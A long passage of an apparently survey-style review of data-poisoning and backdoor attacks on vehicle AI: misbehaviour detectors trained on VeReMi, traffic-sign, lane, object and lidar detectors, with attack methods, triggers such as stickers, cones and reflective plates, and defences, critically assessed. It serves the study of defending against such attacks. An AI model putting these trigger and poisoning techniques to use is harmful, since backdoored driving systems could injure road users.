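Researchers rarely compared detectors before 2018 because they had no common dataset. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) provided the first one, and *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors and more types of attack. Most poisoning experiments on safety messages use the Extension.

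All of VeReMi's messages come from a simulation. The project's documentation describes cars in 1.61 square kilometres of Luxembourg City, with traffic based on realistic data, during a morning rush hour and a quieter afternoon period. Thirty per cent of the vehicles are attackers. Some report a fixed or random position or speed, or add an offset to the true value. Others delay their messages, replay old ones, flood the channel or pretend to be many vehicles at once (a Sybil attack). A labelled version, *VeReMi_Extension*, has 3,194,808 entries, of which 59% are normal.

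The simulation provides correct labels, which would be hard to obtain on a real road, but its attackers follow simple formulas and do not adapt to the detector. Attackers are also far more common than they are likely to be in real traffic, which makes the detectors look better than they would there. Suppose a detector catches 98% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If 30% of messages are malicious, about 98% of its alarms are correct. If one message in a thousand is malicious, the share of correct alarms falls to about 9%.

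Another limit of VeReMi is that it consists of recordings. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that researchers test detectors on them afterwards, and presents a framework that also records how the vehicles respond. A fall in accuracy on VeReMi therefore does not show how many cars would have braked or crashed.

VeReMi's *Datasets* page lists outdated traffic scenarios and the lack of fixed training and test sets among the weaknesses of the older versions. The project released a successor, VeReMi NextGen, in June 2026. It simulates Ingolstadt in Germany, has 20% attackers, and takes its training and test data from separate areas so that a model gains no advantage from having trained on the same streets. VeReMi's maintainers report that attacks are harder to detect in NextGen than in the Extension. None of the poisoning experiments below uses NextGen.

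### Flipped labels in serverless training

In May 2025, Demir, Jafari and colleagues tested label flipping on vehicles that train a detector without a server (*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*). They used the rush-hour data and only one type of misbehaviour, flooding, in which a car sends messages far more often than the standard allows. Of the 100 simulated vehicles, 94 had data, averaging 689 training messages each.

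Without an attack, sharing models raised average accuracy from 68.1%, when each vehicle trained alone, to 80.0%, and raised the worst vehicle's accuracy from 47.2% to 70.4%. Even 80% is modest, since a simple count of messages per second should catch most flooding.

The researchers then flipped labels in both directions, from malicious to benign and from benign to malicious. They poisoned the vehicles whose models had been most accurate when trained alone. Flipping labels can accidentally improve a poor model, because its wrong answers become right ones. The table shows average accuracy across the network, in per cent, by the number of poisoned vehicles and the probability that each of their labels was flipped.

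| Poisoned vehicles | 25% flipped | 50% flipped | 75% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.85 | 75.32 | 74.35 | 73.78 |
| 47 | 75.77 | 73.13 | 73.09 | 66.19 |
| 70 | 75.40 | 71.66 | 62.27 | 53.14 |

When 50% of a poisoned vehicle's labels are flipped, they are no better than random, so the vehicle contributes only noise. With 70 such vehicles, the network still had an accuracy of 72% because the other 24 were unpoisoned. Above 50%, most of a poisoned vehicle's labels are wrong, and the poisoned models increasingly cancel out the unpoisoned ones. When every label on 70 vehicles was flipped, average accuracy was close to that of guessing, and the worst vehicle's accuracy was only 31.5%. This attack poisoned three quarters of the vehicles that had data, a far larger share than in the road-image experiments.

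With half the vehicles fully poisoned, the average was 66.2%, below the 68.1% that vehicles achieved alone on clean data, so honest vehicles would have done better not to cooperate. Cooperation was still worthwhile with 25 poisoned vehicles.

(The paper gives test sets of 3 to 114 messages per vehicle, which would make the result for the worst vehicle very unreliable. But the lowest accuracy without sharing, 0.4720, is not a possible fraction of so few messages, so the researchers probably used a larger test set.)

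The errors spread to vehicles that never exchange models with a poisoned one. Suppose three cars drive in a row and each exchanges models only with its neighbours. The first car has a poisoned model in which one parameter is too high by 6. If every car takes a plain average of its own value and those it receives, the middle car's value is too high by 2 after one exchange, and the last car's is too high by 1 after the next. Retraining on correct data would move the honest cars' values back towards the correct one, but the first car reintroduces its error in every round.

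Demir and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would not normally know which vehicles have the best models, so they also chose vehicles by how well connected they were. An attacker could observe this by listening to the radio traffic. Choosing this way worked just as well. When they fully poisoned the 47 vehicles whose connected groups were largest on average, accuracy fell to 61.0%, five points lower than when they chose vehicles by model accuracy. With 70 vehicles poisoned, it fell to 54.7%.

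Jamming some vehicles' radio links as well could lower or raise accuracy. The lowest average accuracy in the study, 47.2%, came from poisoning 47 vehicles and jamming 47. But when 70 vehicles were fully poisoned, jamming 47 raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.2%, probably because it also stopped some false models from spreading.

### Reinforcement-learning detectors at the roadside

An earlier study, *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, September 2024), placed the detectors in roadside units, fixed radio stations that receive messages from passing cars. It trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The detector flags or accepts each message in a sequence. It receives a reward for a correct decision and a penalty for a wrong one, with the largest penalty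 for a missed attack. Over time it learns to estimate the total future reward of each choice. The rewards depend on the labels, so when a label is false, the detector is rewarded for the wrong decision.

The researchers tried two attacks on one of the units. In the label-flipping attack, an insider relabelled the messages of 5% of the misbehaving vehicles as genuine. In the policy induction attack, an outsider slightly altered the message data on their way into training so that the detector learned decisions the attacker had chosen, in this case the opposite of the correct ones. Because policy induction does not change the labels, it is closer to clean-label poisoning than to label flipping.

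Both attacks clearly lowered the detector's rewards, and policy induction did more damage. The label-flipping result is more surprising, because flipping 5% of a class should raise the decision threshold only from 0.50 to 0.53, according to the threshold calculation for road images. The comparison is rather uneven, though, since policy induction interfered at every training step.

The study mainly tested whether a unit could safely learn from the experience of three donor units when one of them was poisoned. The receiving unit first ran each donor's detector on its own traffic and added up the rewards. It scaled the totals so that the best donor got a trust value of 1 and the worst got 0, and accepted only donors above a threshold. More trusted donors contributed more examples, and the receiving unit discarded examples with no expected improvement over its own estimates. After an early phase,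 it trained only on its own data.

The table gives F-scores as percentages. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). Only honest donors took part at a trust threshold of 0.8, while the poisoned donor also took part at 0.5.

| Attack to detect | No transfer | Honest donors only | With label-flipped donor | With policy-induction donor |
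|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 91.66 | 98.65 | 98.79 | 98.87 |
| Several false-position attacks | 37.41 | 88.40 | 88.22 | 87.74 |
| Several false-speed attacks | 36.96 | 90.62 | 91.35 | 89.97 |
| Unseen flooding with changing identities | 49.12 | 71.45 | 71.44 | 71.50 |

The poisoned donor made almost no difference, which Sedar and colleagues attribute to the weighting of donors and the selection of examples. That is plausible, but the published trust formula always gives the worst donor a value of 0, so the poisoned unit could pass the threshold of 0.5 only by scoring better than an honest one. Either it was still quite a good detector on the receiving unit's traffic, or the experiment did not follow the formula exactly. The formula also ranks donors only against one another, so if all of them were poisoned, the best would still get full trust.

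The F-score of about 71% in the last row is much weaker than it looks. Recall was about 99%, but precision was only 56% and accuracy 57%, which implies that the detector flagged about 98% of all messages. Flagging every message would have given about the same F-score. The transfer therefore did not teach the unit to recognise this unseen attack, and the row cannot be used to tell whether poisoning does any harm.

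### Flipped labels in tyre and location data

Connected cars also send sensor readings to their manufacturers or fleet operators, who can train intrusion detectors on them. In *LFD-IDS*, Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025) attacked such a detector, which uses tyre temperature, tyre pressure, latitude and longitude rather than safety messages. The normal readings are real, but the researchers created the malicious ones by inserting outliers, such as pressures far outside the usual range.

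The attacks build on bagging, a standard technique that trains several models on random samples of the same data and combines their answers, which normally makes the result more stable. In the study, the attacker flips a fixed share of the labels in every sample, so all the models learn from corrupted data. A second attack, based on bootstrapping, follows almost the same steps.

Without an attack, the detector was 99.96% accurate. With the bootstrap attack, its reported accuracy on test data fell to 67.3% when 30% of the labels were false and to 51.1% when half were. The bagging attack reduced it to 49.0% when half the labels were false.

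The result for half is inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The result for 30% is suspicious, because random flips in both directions leave the correct label in the majority, and large networks usually tolerate that well. A network that classified every message correctly would score 70%, 60% and 50% if it were tested against labels of which 30%, 40% and 50% were false. The bootstrap attack's accuracies in the last round of training were 67.3%, 61.1% and 51.1%, and the first and last of these match the reported test results to the second decimal. The test may therefore have measured how many labels were false more than how much the attack harmed the detector. The paper also reports a recall above 99.9% and a miss rate of 2.6% for the unattacked model, although the two should add up to 100%.

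As a defence, Pooranian and colleagues sorted the data into two clusters without using the labels, then replaced the label of every example that lay closer than average to the centre of its cluster. This restored accuracy to more than 99.8%. The defence worked so well because the malicious readings were already outliers. False safety messages often overlap with true ones, so two clusters would not separate them as neatly.

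### Clean-label poisoning

The attacks described so far mostly change labels, which a careful developer can check. The attack in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, October 2026) does not change the labels. The network trains without a server, as in the May 2025 study by several of the same researchers.

The attacker takes some of a vehicle's benign messages and overwrites the features that matter most to the classifier with extreme values that only about the top 1% of malicious messages reach. The messages keep the label "benign". In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the benign messages on each attacked vehicle.

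An example shows why so few altered messages are enough. Suppose a vehicle has 600 benign and 400 malicious messages, and the attacker alters 60 of the benign ones. In any one feature, fewer than about four malicious messages have values as extreme as the altered ones. At least 60 of 64 examples in that small region of the data are labeled "benign", so an ideal classifier would give a message there at most a 6% probability of being malicious. The rest of the data are almost unchanged, whereas label flipping shifts the threshold for the whole source class.

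The researchers measured the attack's success by giving malicious test messages the same extreme values and counting how many the model classified as benign. The success rate rose considerably as they attacked more vehicles, while clean accuracy stayed nearly constant.

Whether these labels are still correct is debatable. In an image, a clean-label attack changes the pixels so slightly that a person would still choose the same label. A safety message is benign if it describes the vehicle truthfully, which an altered message no longer does, so its label is clean only in the sense that nobody has changed it.

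The defence acts on this view and treats the altered messages as mislabelled. Before training, each vehicle gives every benign-labelled message a suspicion score based on five signs:

- the message is closer to the average malicious message than to the average benign one
- many of its features have values typical of the malicious extreme
- many of its 11 nearest neighbours have the label "malicious"
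- the current model finds the label "benign" surprising, which shows up as a high loss
- there are many near-identical copies of it

A message counts as suspicious if its combined score is at least 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The program relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious, up to a fixed number, and may delete others. With this defence, the attack's success rate stayed low even when many vehicles were under attack, and clean accuracy did not fall.

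The fifth sign fits this attack closely because writing the same values into many messages produces copies. The threshold also limits how much poison the defence can find, because poisoned messages raise the mean and the standard deviation. In the ideal case, where all poisoned messages have the same high score and all others the same low score, poisoned messages that make up a share $\epsilon$ of the data score $\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$ standard deviations above the mean. At 10% that is 3.0, well over the threshold of 2.25. Above about 16.5% it is below the threshold, and the defence would flag nothing. The published experiments used only the 10% rate.

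The defence also has to run on the attacked vehicles. This makes sense if the attacker has corrupted only the data that a vehicle collects, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software can switch the defence off.

### When an attack is worth its cost

Sagduyu and colleagues also use a game to study when an attacker would choose to attack and a defender would choose to defend. Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence and $r_D$ the lower rate with it. An attack costs $c_A$ and the defence costs $c_D$. The attacker's payoff is the success rate minus the cost of the attack. The defender's loss is the success rate plus the cost of any defence.

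A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. If $c_A$ is below $r_D$, attacking pays even against a defended network, so the attacker always attacks. The defender then defends if $c_D$ is less than the reduction in the success rate, $r_A - r_D$. If $c_A$ exceeds $r_A$, nobody attacks and nobody needs a defence. The interesting case lies in between:

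$$r_D < c_A < r_A, \qquad 0 < c_D < r_A - r_D$$

Take invented values of $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.3$ and $c_D = 0.15$. Both conditions hold, since 0.3 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.15 is less than 0.6. If the defender always defended, the attacker would give up. The defender would then save the cost of the defence, and the attacker would return. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The attacker attacks with probability

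$$p_A = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D} = \frac{0.15}{0.6} = 0.25,$$

and the defender defends with probability $(r_A - c_A)/(r_A - r_D) = 0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. At these rates the attacker gains nothing on average.

The frequency of attacks thus depends on the cost of the defence, not on the cost of attacking. If $c_D$ fell to 0.06, the attacker would attack only 10% of the time. A better defence also makes attacks less frequent, because it increases $r_A - r_D$, but it does not widen the range in which nobody attacks, which depends only on $r_A$.

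The numbers are hard to apply to real roads. The model measures success rates and costs in the same unit, and nobody has measured either cost. It also sets the defender's loss from a successful attack equal to the attacker's gain. If a missed false message can cause a crash, the defender's loss could be many times larger, and defending would be worthwhile at a much higher cost.

### Is this a backdoor?

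The attack by Sagduyu and colleagues behaves like a backdoor, although they say it works without a learned trigger. The model classifies ordinary messages as before but makes the chosen error when particular values appear. They test the attack by inserting the values used in training into malicious messages, so those values act as the trigger, and at one point they call the clean test data "non-triggered". Members of the same group had tested explicit triggers on VeReMi data a year earlier, in October 2025.

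The one real difference from a typical backdoor is that this trigger might occur by accident. An odd sticker on a sign hardly ever does, but the values here come from the malicious messages themselves, so a few of those might evade the detector unaltered. If many did, the attack would be better described as a general weakening of the detector at extreme values. But the nearly constant clean accuracy suggests that they are few, and messages that are extreme in several features at once should be rarer still. The researchers could settle the question by reporting recall separately for unaltered malicious messages close to the inserted values. Until then, "clean-label backdoor" seems the more accurate name.

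## Backdoors in lane, sign and object recognition

In the clean-label attack on safety messages, the trigger was a set of values in a radio message. A backdoor in a camera or lidar system needs a trigger that the sensor can detect on the road, such as a sticker or a traffic cone. Many researchers instead paste the trigger into recorded images. These digital tests are much easier to run, but they often overstate how well a physical trigger would work on the road.

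### How a network learns a backdoor

To plant a backdoor through training data, the attacker adds the trigger to some examples and pairs them with the output it should produce. The training loss then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c} \ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x',\,y^*)\in D_p} \ell\big(f_w(x'),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $D_c$ contains the clean examples $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $D_p$ contains the triggered examples $x'$ with the attacker's labels $y^*$. The output of the network with parameters $w$ is $f_w(x)$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. *MOBA*, a lidar study by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), uses this form of the loss, with averages instead of sums.

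Label flipping gives similar images conflicting labels, so the network can lower its loss on some only by raising it on others. The two sums above do not conflict in this way, because a single network can learn to label every plain stop sign "stop" and every stop sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit". An ideal model would give "speed limit" a probability of 1 whenever it detected the sticker, and would otherwise learn the same probabilities as without the attack. Ordinary test images contain no sticker, so clean accuracy stays the same.

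The attack works best when the trigger is rare in the clean data. Suppose the attacker adds 20 images of stop signs with a sticker, labelled "speed limit", but the dataset already has five with the same sticker and the correct label. The ideal model then gives "speed limit" a probability of only 80% for such a sign.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, explain how a backdoor works by imagining two networks, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, but a single network can learn both tasks. Suppose a stop sign gets a score of 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 5%. A neuron that responds only to the trigger, such as a sticker, adds 8 to the speed-limit score, raising it to 9 and its probability to 99%. Without the sticker, the neuron outputs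 zero, so the scores stay the same. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons like this in their traffic-sign network, and some detection methods search for them.

The poisoning rate makes no difference in the ideal calculation, but real networks need enough triggered examples to recognise the trigger at different sizes and angles. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of triggered images in a dataset of handwritten digits, the backdoor became more reliable, but the network also made more errors on clean images.

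### Stickers on traffic signs

The attacker in *BadNets* is a company that trains a model for a customer, or a supplier who offers a trained model for download. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes. They digitally added a Post-it-sized sticker to some signs and trained a separate detector for each of three sticker designs. The table gives accuracy on clean signs and, in the last column, the attack success rate, all in per cent.

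| Sticker | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |

Average clean accuracy fell by at most three percentage points, but clean accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 12 points with the bomb sticker. A developer who checked each class separately would therefore have had a reason to investigate.

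The stickers could have caused some of the errors just by covering the signs. Gu and colleagues checked this for a version of the attack meant to cause any misclassification. They also tested a detector without the backdoor on the stickered signs, and its accuracy was 82.0%, eight points lower than on signs without stickers. The backdoored detector's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%.

In their only physical test, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a real sticker can activate the backdoor, but not how often it would do so for a passing car.

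They then retrained a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs. As is common in fine-tuning, they replaced the final layers and left the earlier ones, which extract visual features, unchanged. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network derived from one without a backdoor. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. If the attacker amplified the neurons that responded to the sticker before handing over the model, accuracy on stickered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean ones also fell, to 68.3%.

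According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers worked poorly on physical traffic signs, and that adding images of real triggers to the training data improved them. A sticker used as a trigger affects every vulnerable car that passes until somebody removes it, which gives the attacker little control and makes discovery more likely. *FIGhost* (2025) therefore proposes fluorescent ink, which an attacker can make visible only when needed.

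### Traffic cones and lane detection

A lane detector outputs the positions of points along each lane boundary rather than a class, and its training labels are lines that annotators have drawn on the images. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to attack such a system with a physical trigger. Their trigger was two traffic cones in an arrangement that looks harmless on a road but did not occur in the common driving datasets they inspected.

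In the first method, the attacker adds the cones to an image and redraws a lane boundary so that it leads into the next lane. A dishonest annotation firm could do this, but a careful reviewer would notice the wrong line.

The second method alters only the images. Training programs usually shrink photographs before the network receives them, and an attacker who knows the shrinking method can hide one picture inside another. At full size, a reviewer sees a right-hand bend with correctly drawn lanes and no cones. After shrinking, the picture shows a left-hand bend with cones, but the annotation still marks the lanes of the right-hand bend. The label looks correct to the reviewer, as in clean-label poisoning, but it is wrong for the image the network trains on. The attacker has to guess the shrinking method, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues checked used one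 of two common functions.

They tested four lane detectors on TuSimple, a dataset of American motorway images with 3,626 training examples. With the first method, they poisoned between 20 and 100 images, or 0.6% to 2.8% of the training set. They measured the effect as the angle between the detected lane direction and the correct one. On images with cones, the average deviation was 16 to 25 degrees after 20 poisoned images, and 21 to 25 degrees after 100. Unpoisoned detectors deviated by 1 to 3 degrees on the same images. The second method caused deviations of 21 to 35 degrees. Neither method had much effect on images without cones.

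These digital tests used only 50 triggered images each, and it is unclear how often the attack worked. Han and colleagues put the success rate at about 96% in their introduction, but in an appendix they describe the rates calculated from misplaced lane points as very low. They say this is because the calculation counts every lane boundary in the picture, while the attack moves only those of the car's own lane. The average angle avoids this problem, but it does not show how many of the 50 images fooled the detector.

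They also tested the attack on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The smaller vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This is the clearest demonstration that a lane-detection backdoor can steer a vehicle off the road. The road tests were individual demonstrations without a success rate, so they do not show how reliable the attack was.

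Han and colleagues then tried existing defences:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images and retrains the rest. With 400 of the 1,024 neurons in one layer removed, clean accuracy fell from 94% to 78%. Accuracy on images with cones should have risen if the backdoor had gone, but it fell from 70% to 63%.
- Median filtering smooths an image to destroy a hidden picture. The cones were still there afterwards.
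- Neural Cleanse and STRIP, two methods of detecting backdoors, could not be used because they examine predicted classes, which a lane detector does not have.

A developer who looked at the images after shrinking them would see the cones and the mismatched lines. Han and colleagues think developers are unlikely to look because shrinking usually happens inside the training program, but saving a sample of the shrunken images for review would not be difficult.

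### Changing views and weather

From a distance, a cone covers a few pixels near the middle of a car's camera image. As the car approaches, the cone grows, moves towards the edge and changes shape with the viewing angle. Sunlight and shadow also alter its colours. A network that has learned the cone as a trigger at one position and in one light may not recognise it under other conditions.

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used TuSimple images to measure how a backdoor's success changes with the trigger's position and the lighting. They trained the LaneATT detector to shift all lanes sideways by 60 pixels when cones appeared in the image. The attack success rate, defined as the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them, was 94% with the cones in their original position, 55% with the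 cones elsewhere in the image, 51% in simulated sunlight and 52% in shadow.

Even these low figures overstate the attack's remaining effect. On another detector, PolyLaneNet, a simple white square scored between 52.6% and 52.9% under every condition, including the original one. The score varied so little that a trigger with no effect would probably get the same, perhaps because the measure also counts parts of the image with no lane. By that standard, sunlight disabled the cone trigger completely.

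Zhang and colleagues' BadLANE attack replaces the cones with a loose cluster of brown pixels that resembles mud. The cluster's shape and position differ in every poisoned image, so neither predicts the attacker's label. The network learns to respond to enough mud-coloured pixels in one area, and these remain visible from most angles. To handle changes in light and weather, a second network generates versions of the trigger as it would look in sun, shadow, rain and snow.

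When Zhang and colleagues removed the second network, LaneATT's average attack success rate under changes of light and weather fell from 93% to 83%, but the rate under different views hardly changed. When they also replaced the shapeless cluster with a fixed brown square, the rate under different views fell from 92% to 71%. Both parts of the design therefore work roughly as intended.

They report an average gain of 25.15 percentage points in attack success over earlier methods, which is the mean of the gains for four kinds of false lane. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over four detectors and the various views and weather conditions, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

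| Effect on the lanes | Three earlier methods, average | Cones alone | BadLANE | Gain over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lanes disappear | 33.4 | 40.5 | 94.6 | 61.2 |
| Lanes shift sideways | 66.3 | 70.3 | 90.7 | 24.5 |
| Lanes rotate | 72.0 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 14.5 |
| Bends become straight | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 0.5 |

Most of the gain comes from making lanes disappear. Straightening bends left almost no room for gain, probably because the false lanes largely coincide with the true ones. The average also includes two weak methods, a white square and a faint overlaid image, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from image classification. Compared with the cones alone, the mean gain is about 21 points.

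All these results come from edited images. For a physical test, Zhang and colleagues used a JetBot, a small robot car, on a straight indoor track at 1 km/h. It left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with mud-patterned stickers on the track and in 75% to 85% of runs with dirt on the lens, compared with 5% to 10% on a clean track with a clean lens. Its 180 runs make this the best-counted physical test of a lane backdoor. But every run used the poisoned detector. An unpoisoned detector might also lose the lane with a dirty lens, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the backdoor.

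A trigger that resembles ordinary mud is also riskier for the attacker, because real mud would sometimes activate it and a developer who tested the car on dirty roads might notice the failures.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested BadLANE on CULane, a dataset of crowded city streets. With LaneATT and shifted lanes, BadLANE's attack success rate was 54%, compared with 90% on TuSimple. Part of the difference is because CULane is harder, as even an unpoisoned LaneATT places only 75% of its lane points correctly. Zhang and colleagues had reported similar trends on both datasets.

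The newer attack by Liao and colleagues reached 74% in the same city test. It uses an image generator to blend the trigger, mud or a cone, into the scene where the detector is most sensitive. The attacker must therefore know which detector the developer will use, which the cone attack of 2022 did not require. A program for recognising manipulated images flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned city images but fewer than 3% of those from the newer attack.

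For their physical test, Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs of real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. The attack success rate was 57%, and it fell to between 45% and 49% when they digitally added rain, blur or obstructions. Without a score for the same roads with no cones, it is hard to tell how much of the 57% the trigger caused. The test did not use the detector's output to drive a vehicle.

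Retraining on clean images weakened both attacks without removing them. Fifty passes through the clean data lowered BadLANE's success rate by 7 percentage points and the newer attack's by 11. Pruning weakened the backdoors substantially only when it also ruined normal lane detection. With BadLANE, removing 125 of 512 neurons cut clean accuracy from 95% to 30% but left attack success at 62%. In the newer study, removing 400 of 512 neurons cut attack success from 74% to 16% and clean accuracy from 74% to 21%.

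### Missed and invented objects

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score, so a backdoor can do more than change a class. According to *BadDet+*, Chan and colleagues distinguished four effects in 2022: the detector detects a nonexistent object at the trigger, misclassifies the object next to it, misclassifies every object in the image, or misses an object. A missed pedestrian is the most obvious danger to life, but a false detection can make a car brake in front of following traffic.

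To make objects disappear, the attacker deletes their bounding boxes from the training labels, so the network learns to treat any object carrying the trigger as background. Early versions of this attack hid one chosen class. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) extended it to objects of any class and included physical tests.

Researchers have also tried triggers that people can wear or carry, such as a particular T-shirt or a basketball. *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that most attacks of this kind link one trigger to one object and try to simulate every condition in which a camera might see it, sometimes with an image generator. *DETOUR* (2026) aims for a backdoor that responds to the trigger from several viewpoints and anywhere in the image. BadLANE addressed the same problem for lanes.

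### Backdoors in lidar

Lidar produces a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness that depends on how well the surface reflects the laser. A detector draws three-dimensional boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in this cloud. Colours and printed patterns hardly matter, so the trigger has to be an object with a recognisable shape or reflection.

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first lidar backdoor. Vehicles with the poisoned detector failed to properly detect a car that had a large ball on its roof. The ball worked in physical tests, but it is easy to notice. *BadFusion* (2024) showed that a detector that combines camera and lidar data is also vulnerable. A sticker on a vehicle, visible only to the camera, was enough to mislead the system's three-dimensional detection.

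Chaturvedi and colleagues, most of whom had worked on *BadFusion*, argued in 2025 that earlier lidar attacks did not account for the trigger's material. They made a small coated plate that reflects laser light strongly from many angles and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. They added simulated plates to 15% of the training examples in KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. The simulation reproduced the coating's brightness and produced fewer points at greater distances, as a real lidar does. They also changed the labels so that the box around the car was much too small or missing.

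They then made about 500 outdoor recordings with the real plate on a car, at various distances and angles. The table shows the percentage by which each attack shrank the box in these recordings, for three lidar detectors.

| Detector | Method of the 2022 ball attack | BadLiDet (2023) | MOBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 43.3 | 49.7 | 93.9 |
| SECOND | 34.3 | 40.2 | 94.0 |
| PointPillars | 39.5 | 46.2 | 90.2 |

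Chaturvedi and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but define them as the proportion by which the box shrinks, not the share of cases in which the attack works. They also tested the older methods with the same flat sign as a trigger, including the attack that originally used a ball. The comparison is therefore fair to the simulation method but not to the original attacks.

On a detector that combined lidar with a camera, the plate had a 96% success rate, although the researchers had poisoned only the lidar data. A similar-looking white paper sign had a 46% success rate. Its reflection may have been similar enough to the plate's to partly activate the backdoor, or any flat object in the window may disturb the detector. Recordings with an unpoisoned detector would distinguish between these explanations. The tests used real objects and a real sensor, but no vehicle used the detector's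 output to drive.

*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) reduced the access that a lidar attacker needs, with a clean-label attack that requires no knowledge of the victim's detector. The attacker adds a dense cluster of points to some cars in the training data but keeps their correct label, "car", so $y^*$ in the training loss is the true label. The detector learns to treat the cluster as evidence of a car. When the same cluster later appears on a pedestrian or cyclist, the detector may report a car there.

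The researchers altered 16 of 3,260 training recordings, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and tested the PointPillars detector on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists with the cluster added. As a control, they repeated the attack with a cluster of random points. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Cluster | Pedestrian read as car | Pedestrian missed | Cyclist read as car | Cyclist missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
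| Random points | 29 | 71 | 55 | 45 |
| Optimised points | 63 | 37 | 83 | 15 |

With the optimised points, the detector classified an average of 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists as cars. But the random cluster made it miss or misclassify all of them, so optimising the points mainly changed the kind of error. That may even reduce the danger, since a vehicle may still brake for a pedestrian it has mistaken for a car, but not for one it has missed.

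It is also doubtful how much of the disruption is due to a backdoor. The cluster starts as a ball of points two metres across, larger than the pedestrian it covers, and the researchers insert 1,000 points where a distant pedestrian would normally produce very few. In 360 tests, the poisoning rate affected the share of disrupted detections far less than the share of people classified as cars. An unpoisoned detector might therefore also miss a pedestrian inside such a cluster, which would be evasion rather than a backdoor. The main comparison does not include that test.

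The attack transferred less well to the SECOND detector, even with a poisoning rate of 10% and a more lenient definition of success. The optimised cluster made SECOND detect 47.5% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars, compared with 56.5% for random points. The cluster did better only when Parsons and Li counted just the cars detected with at least 50% confidence, with a rate of 25.5% compared with 8.0% for random points.

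*Mirage*'s results are all digital, and Parsons and Li leave physical testing to future work. Size could be a serious obstacle, because the attack rarely produced a car when the radius of the initial ball was 0.9 metres or less. They tested no defences. A filter that deletes unusual clusters before detection might remove the trigger, but they warn that aggressive filtering could also delete the few points that reveal a distant pedestrian.

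## Backdoors in models that predict and plan driving

Lane, sign and object detectors describe the road at one moment. An automated car must also predict where other road users will go and decide how to steer and brake. Researchers have planted backdoors in models for these tasks too. The training objective is the same as for a sign classifier, but the output is a path, a driving action, a sentence or a few frames of predicted video.

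### When the output is not a class

A classifier's answer either matches the attacker's class or does not. A predicted path consists of coordinates that can be wrong by any amount. *DTP-Attack* (2026), a study of evasion, notes that this makes an attack's goal harder to define. Researchers often use the average displacement error,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T}{T},$$

where $d_t$ is the straight-line distance between the predicted and the correct position at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. If a path runs 1, 2 and 3 metres too far to the left at three successive steps, the error is 2 metres. A path that stays in its lane but runs 2 metres ahead of schedule has the same error, although it is usually much less dangerous.

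Researchers check whether a model's written answer contains the attacker's words, or whether a certain object is still present in its predicted video. Defences that examine predicted classes, such as Neural Cleanse, do not work on these outputs, just as they do not work on those of lane detectors.

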